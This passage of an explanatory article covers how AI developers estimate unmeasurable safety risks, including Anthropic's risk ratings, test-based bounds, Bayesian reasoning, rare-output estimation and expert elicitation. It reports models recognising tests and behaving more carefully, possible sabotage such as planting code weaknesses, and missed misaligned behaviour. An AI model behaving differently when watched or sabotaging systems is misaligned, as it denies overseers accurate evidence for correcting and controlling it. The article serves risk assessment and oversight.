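# How AI developers should state and revise uncertainty about safety risks they cannot measure

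## What developers are estimating and why they cannot measure it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have begun to publish assessments of how likely those systems are to cause severe harm. Most of the harms that worry them have never happened, so developers cannot estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. They rely instead on tests, the record of earlier systems and the judgement of their own staff. Nuclear engineers have mature methods for estimating the chance of rare accidents, but the equivalent methods for AI are still young, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

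Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It was Anthropic's first full report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and rated four risks.

| Risk | What Anthropic means by it | Rating | Main grounds |
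|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous hidden goals in testing; monitoring; limited skill at long covert plans |
| Automated research and development | Models speed up research enough to upset the balance of power or to let AI escape human control | Very low | The model cannot yet do all the work of human researchers |
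| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups obtain such weapons with a model's help | Very low but not negligible | Filters that block dangerous answers; few known ways around them |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups develop weapons worse than anything seen so far | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | Limited capability |

None of the four ratings comes with a probability, so one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in a million. (By August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).) The February report does include numbers for some components of the risks. For example, Anthropic repeats an earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks (tricks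 for getting past a model's safeguards) would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. But Anthropic says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the risk from automated research.

That likelihood is an unmeasured quantity, meaning a safety-relevant number, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for which no direct measurement exists. Suppose, by contrast, that a company sells a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code on its own, and the agent sometimes deletes a file that the user told it to keep. Testers run 1,000 sessions and count ten deletions, so the rate in testing is about 1%. They can run more sessions to get a more precise figure, but nobody can do the same for the quantities behind Anthropic's table.

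### Four quantities and what stands in the way

The first quantity developers are estimating is the yearly chance that a model's misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, contribute to a catastrophe. They cannot measure this chance because there are no such events to count. Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control over AI as a risk for which analysts lack relevant historical data. Waiting does not help much. If the chance were the same every year, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly chances above 63%.

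The eight pathways to harm that Anthropic lists for this risk, such as a model planting weaknesses in code for a later model to use, are conditions that make a later catastrophe more likely, rather than catastrophes themselves. As an example of the size of increase it has in mind, the company gives a proportional rise of 50% or more in that likelihood. Developers are therefore partly estimating a change in another probability that nobody has measured. Even after a confirmed act of sabotage, analysts would have to argue about how much it had raised that probability.

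The definition can also change between reports. In August Anthropic defined its misalignment quantity as expected total harm, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Expected total harm is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. It can rise if the possible catastrophes get bigger, even when the yearly chance of a catastrophe does not change, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

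Developers cannot directly measure "uplift", the help that a model gives to someone making a weapon, because the experiment would be unethical. It would give a model to one group of would-be attackers, withhold it from another and compare their success. Anthropic ran a substitute in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet scored 25%. The group that also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is 2.53 times the first group's score, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger safeguards. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

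The ratio of 2.53 between the two grades is evidence about the quality of written plans, but it does not mean that an attacker becomes 2.53 times as likely to succeed. A score 13 points higher would have raised the ratio to about 3.0, over the threshold. Anthropic gives reasons why such results translate poorly to real attacks: it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the tasks are only stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

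Developers need to know the rate of a rare dangerous behaviour before release, but the millions of interactions that could help them measure it come only with deployment, and a model may behave differently under test. Anthropic calls this difference the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in a test, and this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to go along with misuse. Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the internal signals that mark a situation as a test, and ran most of their important evaluations both with and without that intervention. They concluded that the problem was under control at this level of capability. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

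Suppose the agent in the file-deletion case is more careful whenever a session looks artificial. Then the 1% figure is too low, and running another 100,000 test sessions would make it more precise without correcting the bias.

Testers also see only the situations they think of. Anthropic knows of no way to rule out bad behaviour in untested scenarios, and it assumed in its February report that some rare, undiscovered forms exist. It tried to test whether a model could misbehave so rarely that evaluations would miss it, but did not trust the result because the model had attempted the task so poorly. Deployment does not fill the gap, because the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, beyond voluntary reports from users and researchers through ordinary channels.

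How much AI speeds up AI research changes as new models replace old ones. Measuring it requires comparing research done with a model against the same research done without it, and the developer may well have a more capable model before the comparison is finished. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model in February. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* records that by mid-July the company had Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. The weapons-planning trial had the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6, so the figure in the February report is for Claude Opus 4.

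Developers can use quick tests in place of direct measurement, but these tests become less able to rule out a risk as models improve. On one internal suite of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher. The company then relied largely on a staff survey, in which guesses at the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. Even an exact figure would not show how much faster research progresses, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

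All of these obstacles apply to estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. There have been no such events to count, no experiment to measure the chance would be acceptable, a new model appears every few months, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

### What the numbers would mean

Probability has two common meanings, and risk reports need both. As a frequency, it is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases. The 1% rate of file deletion is a frequency. As a degree of belief, it is how strongly a person expects something, given their evidence. "There is a 30% chance that our next agent will delete more files than this one" can only be a belief, since there will be just one next agent. The yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is also a belief. Such beliefs are not arbitrary, because they have to fit the evidence and obey the arithmetic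 of probability, and events can show how accurate a forecaster's stated beliefs were.

The 1% figure is uncertain in two ways. The first is chance variation. Even if the true rate were exactly 1%, one batch of 1,000 sessions might show seven deletions and the next thirteen, and no amount of study would remove that variation from the next batch. The second is lack of knowledge. The testers do not know the true rate, but running more sessions reduces that uncertainty. They also may not know whether customers' sessions resemble their own, and more sessions of the same sort would not help them find out. Most of the uncertainty in Anthropic's table is lack of knowledge that more of the same testing would not reduce.

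A range is a lower and an upper value for a quantity, with the probability that the true value lies between them. From ten deletions in 1,000 sessions, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The 95% means that if the testers repeatedly drew fresh batches of sessions and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, though people often read it that way.

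A credible interval does give the probability that the true rate lies within a range, but it requires a starting assumption. An analyst who begins by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, then updates on the ten deletions, will put 95% of her probability between about 0.55% and 1.8%. This is close to the confidence interval because the data affect the result much more than her starting assumption does. Suppose a colleague remembers that the previous version of the agent deleted two files in 1,000 sessions, and he considers the versions similar enough to pool the data. His interval runs from about 0.35% to 1.05%. Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about whether the old version is evidence about the new one.

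Anthropic relies on the same kind of judgement. Part of its argument about sabotage risk is that Claude Opus 4.5 had been widely used without showing warning signs of hidden goals, and that Opus 4.6 is similar enough in training and capability for that record to count as evidence. Anthropic adds that this argument would not cover every future model. With so little data, any useful range for the probability of a catastrophe will be a credible interval, so readers need to know whose beliefs it expresses and what those people assumed.

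A risk estimate also depends on whose contribution it counts. Suppose customers run ten million agent sessions a year across the industry. The company's agent handles one million of them and deletes a file in 1%, or 10,000 sessions. Rival agents handle the other nine million and delete a file in 0.8%, or 72,000 sessions. The absolute risk is the total from all agents, 82,000 deletions. The marginal risk is what this company adds to a stated baseline. If its customers would otherwise have used a rival's agent, 8,000 deletions would have happened anyway, and the company adds 2,000. If they would otherwise have written their code by hand and lost no files, it adds all 10,000.

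Anthropic defines "absolute" risk slightly differently, as the level of risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, that is 1% of ten million, or 100,000 deletions. The company believes that each of its four ratings holds for both marginal risk and absolute risk in this sense. It cautions that its progress may also help or push other developers to build dangerous systems sooner, perhaps without matching safeguards. None of the four ratings includes this effect, which could be larger than the direct risk.

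### Estimate, confidence and decision

"We think the risk is low, so we released the model" combines an estimate, a level of confidence in its basis, and a decision, each of which can be right or wrong separately. In the file-deletion case, the developer estimates that the agent deletes a protected file in about 1% of sessions. The developer might have only modest confidence in the basis for that estimate, because the testers used only short tasks and small projects, and might still decide to release the agent with an undo button. Better testing could raise the confidence without changing the estimate, and a company with more cautious customers could accept the same estimate and level of confidence but decide not to release.

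The clearest real case of the split comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the rigour of each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim. It agreed with the main claim, that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. One gap in the logic was that Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, when AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. METR's agreement rested largely on outside evidence, which included its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report.

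Anthropic's wording for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", at least includes both an estimate and some doubt about its basis. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic judged that its continued development and deployment passed a societal cost-benefit test, because staying at the frontier lets it do beneficial work. It had also not extended its strongest filters to every use that might help someone design a novel weapon, since doing so could hold back useful research in the life sciences. Someone could accept every estimate in the table and still reject these decisions, because they also depend on a judgement about whether the benefits justify the risk.

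Established risk management keeps these stages separate. Ziosi and colleagues describe how analysts first estimate a harm's likelihood and severity, then compare the result with criteria set beforehand, and only then decide on release. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, usually for a model's capabilities rather than its risk, and apply them in different ways. A company that estimates the risk, sets the limit and profits from the release is clearly tempted to let profit influence its estimate, which is a good reason to publish the estimate, the limit and the release decision separately.

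Keeping them separate also gives the work an order. The developer gathers evidence, turns it into a range, states the range in words or numbers that readers will understand as intended, and revises it when new evidence comes in. For the coding agent, ten deletions in 1,000 tests become a range of 0.5% to 1.8%, and the company tells customers to expect a deletion in about one session in a hundred, probably between one in 200 and one in 55. After the agent goes on sale, the company finds 300 deletions in the logs of the first 10,000 customer sessions, a rate of about 3%, which is well outside the published range. The testers had counted correctly, but their sessions were not like their customers' sessions, and they could not have learned this from the original 1,000 tests.

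## What clean test results can rule out

Suppose the company retrains its coding agent, and the new version completes 10,000 test sessions without deleting a protected file. Its true deletion rate could still be above zero. An agent that deletes a protected file in one session in 20,000 has about a 61% chance of passing the same tests.

Call the true rate p and the number of tests n. Assume that every session carries the same chance of failure and that the sessions are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. Each session is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

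(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03% per session, which still allows about 300 deletions in a million customer sessions.

The company needs three million clean sessions to bring the 95% bound down to one in a million, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. A single deletion among the 10,000 sessions would raise the 95% bound to about 0.047%.

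A Bayesian analyst who again starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, gets nearly the same answer. After n clean sessions, her probability that the rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n + 1), so the upper end of her 95% credible interval is about 3/(n + 1). Her average estimate of the rate is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01% when n is 10,000. Her probability that the next m sessions will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which for the same n is about one half for another 10,000 sessions and about 1% for a million.

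The uniform prior is strange for a coding agent, because it gives a 50% chance that the agent deletes files in more than half of its sessions. A more realistic prior would lower the bound, but the company would have to defend that prior with evidence from outside the tests.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers faced this problem when aircraft began to depend on software. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer with no prior knowledge who watches a program run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give the program an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, the observer must first watch it do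 so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

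Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so those that remain after each repair are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the clean record from before the repair no longer fully applies. The same is true when a developer retrains an AI model after each failure.

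A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's method has produced ten successes out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers had no way to validate extreme reliability in systems that relied on complex software.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to run thousands of copies of a model at once, and three million sessions of a coding agent may be affordable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software and the method for judging the results can be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical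 limit on what testers can show, because it depends on the system and the evidence available.

For the coding agent, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.04% if the automatic checker misses one deletion in five. If the checker never detects deletions made by a script the agent wrote, the tests put no upper bound on the rate of those deletions.

Records with too little detail cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. This software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. The paper finds that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

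### Adding what was known before the tests

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior evidence without claiming to know more than she does. She states only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the prior that gives the least favourable result after the tests, and the assessor reports that result.

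Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than a goal, ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. When the tests are clean, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, where a clean run is least able to expose an unacceptable system. The assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

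Suppose the goal is at most one deletion per million sessions, and the claim is that the rate is at most 0.03%. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs about 2,500 clean sessions, while one who starts out 10% confident needs about 17,200. The simple bound required 10,000 regardless of the assessor's prior confidence.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars, using a human record of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who began 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles, and one who began 10% confident would need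 476 million. Neither could use miles without a death to support a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because the stated belief gives no reason to favor any lower death rate.

The same paper also covers new versions, which matter especially to AI developers. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further testing. If she is 99% confident, she needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if she is 80% confident, she needs about 170 million. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5's record as evidence about Opus 4.6. The strength of that evidence therefore depends heavily on how sure the company can be that the newer model is no worse.

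Both the simple bound and these calculations assume independent tests. Suppose the 10,000 coding sessions came from 100 prompts, each run 100 times, and each prompt either always or never causes a deletion. The sessions then amount to only 100 independent tests, and the company's bound is about 3%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include her doubts about independence in the calculation. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a system with a 10% failure rate has a 90% chance of a clean run of any length. If the assessor gives some weight to such cases, further clean tests can eventually lower her conservative confidence in the system, because a very long clean run is more likely if the tests are linked than if they are independent and the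 failure rate is merely adequate.

The method is conservative only about the claim the assessor is making. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that different claims have different worst-case priors. If the company moves from claiming a rate below 0.03% to predicting no deletions in the next million sessions, it has to find the worst-case prior again.

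### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Developers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen at random. Suppose the coding agent deletes a protected file only when a file name contains an unusual symbol, and such a symbol appears in one session in 100,000. Testers can put the symbol into every session. If 20% of those sessions end in a deletion, the rate in ordinary use is 20% of one in 100,000, or two in a million. In this technique, called importance sampling, testers make the dangerous inputs more common than they are in ordinary use, then adjust the estimate for the difference.

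Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They used very small models, with one to four layers. They first ran about four billion random inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of text, and picked tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to be of much use.

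Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such inputs. These record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to it, and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. The best of them beat random sampling. All the experiments concerned single-token outputs and artificial inputs, while a harmful act by an agent may take hundreds of steps.

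*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, notes that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. The best method based on internal activity tended to estimate too high.

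Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in a million could be six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method searches through the model's possible internal states, moving closer to the rare output at each step. Its estimates were less biased than those of the best earlier method, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method ranked first depended on how errors were penalised. The older method tended to overestimate, which became an advantage when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer the older method.

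In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries, and extrapolated the trend to larger numbers of queries.

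Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 0.5% chance. The method assumes that the natural logarithm of this probability shrinks toward zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. Here it goes from −6.9 to −5.3, so the method forecasts about −4.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and −3.1 for the worst in 100,000. The last value corresponds to a probability of about 4%.

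Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

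These results make the method useful for finding problems before release, but they do not bound the risk. Jones and colleagues gave no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts and never tested beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. They also assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, although real attackers change their queries in response to the model.

### When the tests may not represent deployment

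The possibility that tests do not represent deployment needs its own place in the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply a formula for it. They were writing about risks such as a disaster caused by a particle collider, where a scientific argument may give an extremely low probability but the argument itself may be wrong:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

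Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, suppose the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance is then just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

In the coding agent's case, the argument is that clean tests imply clean sessions for customers. Suppose the testers, having seen the results, think there is a 5% chance that the tests were uninformative, perhaps because the agent recognises a test and takes more care, and that if they were, the agent deletes a file in 1% of customers' sessions. The second half of the formula is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, which is an expected 500 deletions per million sessions. More clean tests of the same kind do not reduce this figure.

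| Clean tests | 95% upper bound if the tests are informative | Overall chance of a deletion per session, with a 5% doubt about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.145% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.060% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.051% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.050% |

The last column uses the Bayesian average from the uniform prior for the case where the tests are informative. After 10,000 tests, the company has most of the benefit that testing can give. Its confidence that the rate is below 0.03% is also about 90%, compared with 95% from the simple calculation.

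The 5% is a judgement, and a long run of clean sessions can be a reason to raise it. If the testers had expected a deletion rate of about 0.1%, the chance of seeing no deletions in 10,000 sessions was about one in 22,000. An agent that recognised the tests would easily produce the same result.

One objection to the formula is that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the doubt can never be removed, since any new argument might also be flawed. They answer that a second, independent argument still reduces the doubt. Suppose the company runs a monitored pilot with real customers, and the pilot has an independent 10% chance of being uninformative. The chance that both sources of evidence fail is then 0.5%, and the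 contribution from flawed evidence falls from 0.05% to 0.005%.

That calculation works only if the two flaws are unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini warned against assuming this for programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two test suites may likewise look artificial to a model for the same reasons, so evidence from real use is more helpful than a second suite, which could do little about evaluation awareness.

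METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect problems, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence against conspicuous failures, but much weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour that the model hides.

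### Intervals on published scores

Tests of what a model can do become less informative when the model passes nearly all of them. METR's time-horizon estimates illustrate this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

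Suppose a test suite has 20 tasks at each of five lengths, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A model with a true horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds at half of tasks that long, solves about 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1 of them. Because the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than four hours, a typical 95% interval for the horizon runs from about 3 to 5 hours. A later model has a true horizon of 32 hours. It solves about 16 of the 20 longest tasks and nearly all the others, so its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the suite. If the curve relating success to task length has the same shape as before, a typical interval now runs from about 12 to 87 hours. A developer whose safety argument required that the model could not do 40-hour tasks would learn little from this suite.

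Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they cost more to build and run. Using simulations based on METR's data, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) found that evaluators with limited budgets could detect new abilities substantially late if they carried on as usual. The paper recommended METR's curve-fitting approach to reduce the delay.

Readers can see this kind of uncertainty only if developers publish it. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post on the blog Asimov's Addendum, criticised AI companies for typically giving single scores without intervals, even in tests for extreme risks. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, replied in a comment on Gelman's blog that the company measures error bars internally. He said they are missing from its publications because of bad convention, laziness and the attempt to write for a worldwide audience.

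Sanders also gave an example of why the right interval can be unclear. Suppose a test has 150 questions, with ten answers sampled for each, and the model scores 70%. If all 1,500 answers are independent, the margin is about 2 percentage points either way. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, the repeats add no information and the margin is about 7 points.

The reporting of error margins has improved somewhat. An Anthropic paper on adding error bars to evaluations recommended repeated sampling, suitable standard errors and enough questions to detect real differences. In March 2025, the post still found that the documents accompanying new models generally lacked intervals. By February 2026, Anthropic was giving a margin for at least some important results, such as plus or minus 13 points for its weapons-planning score.

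Margins of error from repeated sampling can still be too narrow, because scores also change with the wording of the questions. A developer who asks each question a thousand times in the same words gets a precise score for that wording, but may get a noticeably different score after rephrasing the questions.

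## Asking experts for ranges

When tests stop giving useful numbers, developers ask people instead, as Anthropic did when it surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Ecologists and nuclear engineers have long used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people who know the subject. They have found that the wording of a question and what the organiser does with the answers can greatly change the result.

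### Turning a judgement into an interval

Ecologists often use the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. An organiser recruits a diverse group, and each member investigates the questions and privately writes down a first estimate. The organiser then shows the group everyone's answers without their names, and a facilitator leads a discussion in which members compare evidence and check that they understood the questions in the same way. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser aggregates these mathematically, without requiring the members to agree.

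To get a range from each person, the organiser asks four questions, which Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, word roughly as follows:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

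People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. This format reduces the problem, compared with asking everyone for the same fixed percentiles. But the answers then come at different confidence levels, so the organiser has to convert them to a common one, usually 80%. If c is the person's stated confidence in percent, the conversion is:

lower bound = best − (best − lowest) × 80/c

upper bound = best + (highest − best) × 80/c

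Suppose the company with the coding agent asks two engineers how many of the next 10,000 customer sessions will end in a deletion. The first answers 35 to 200, with a best estimate of 80, and is 60% confident in that range. The second answers 40 to 130, with a best estimate of 70, and is 90% confident. When both ranges are converted to 80% confidence, the first widens to 20 to 240 and the second narrows to about 43 to 123. The first range was less than twice as wide as the second before the conversion, but is almost three times as wide after it.

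The conversion is only a rough aid to discussion, and Hemming and colleagues encourage people to change their answers if the converted interval does not match what they believe. The four answers also do not define a full probability distribution. They do not specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or a most likely value, or how the remaining 20% of the probability is split between values above and below the interval.

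The formula works badly for very small probabilities. Suppose an expert's best estimate for the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, her lowest plausible value is one in a million, and she is 50% confident in her range. The formula gives a negative lower bound. Cutting it off at zero, as the ecologists did, would suggest that she thinks the catastrophe may be impossible. Stretching the interval on a logarithmic scale instead gives a lower bound of about one in 16 million.

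Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 predictions about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups gave first estimates. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 45 changed at least one answer. One participant first predicted that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute tow, apparently confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover. The participant realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the actual count of 0.14.

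The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals. Some individuals did better than their group, but the organisers could not have picked them out beforehand by their credentials. The organisers could check the predictions because scientists measured the quantities within months. Nobody can check estimates of the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe this way.

### Weighting experts by their record

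Most users of the IDEA protocol give each person's answer equal weight. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which are questions the organiser has the answers to. The organiser usually asks 10 to 15 of them alongside the real questions. Calibration questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real ones, and the experts should not already know the answers. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

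Suppose the organiser asks 20 calibration questions. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, about one true value should fall below her 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The online supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the calibration score as a p-value, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The calculation compares the observed share s in each of the four bins with the expected share p, for N questions:

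2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The analyst then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the counts of true values in an expert's four bins are 2, 8, 8 and 2, the expert scores 0.62. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half of the expert's 90% intervals have missed, and the score is about 0.00014. The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ between experts much less than calibration scores do, so the badly calibrated expert gets almost no weight.

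Hemming and colleagues report that this weighting beat equal weighting in 76 of 78 studies. But the analysts in those comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the weighted answer. For a fairer comparison, analysts typically set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and test the combined estimate on the other 20%, according to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *4.6.2 Out-of-sample validation*.

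Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting did better in 32 studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, and in 26 when tested on questions held back for the purpose. On the held-back questions, its ranges were much narrower than the equally weighted ones but not as well calibrated. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, found that both methods beat relying on the best single expert, but that performance weighting no longer clearly beat equal weighting on new questions. Hemming and colleagues applied performance weighting to the reef predictions and concluded that it can help, but that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance.

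AI developers could write calibration questions about next month's test scores or the number of jailbreaks that researchers will report this quarter. The answers would show which staff give ranges that are far too narrow. They would be weaker evidence about who can judge the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on events that no one has seen. A developer with only a few such questions would do better to weight everyone's ranges equally, since it could easily mistake luck for skill.

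### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Even equally weighted estimates can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The average of the three probabilities is about 3.4%.

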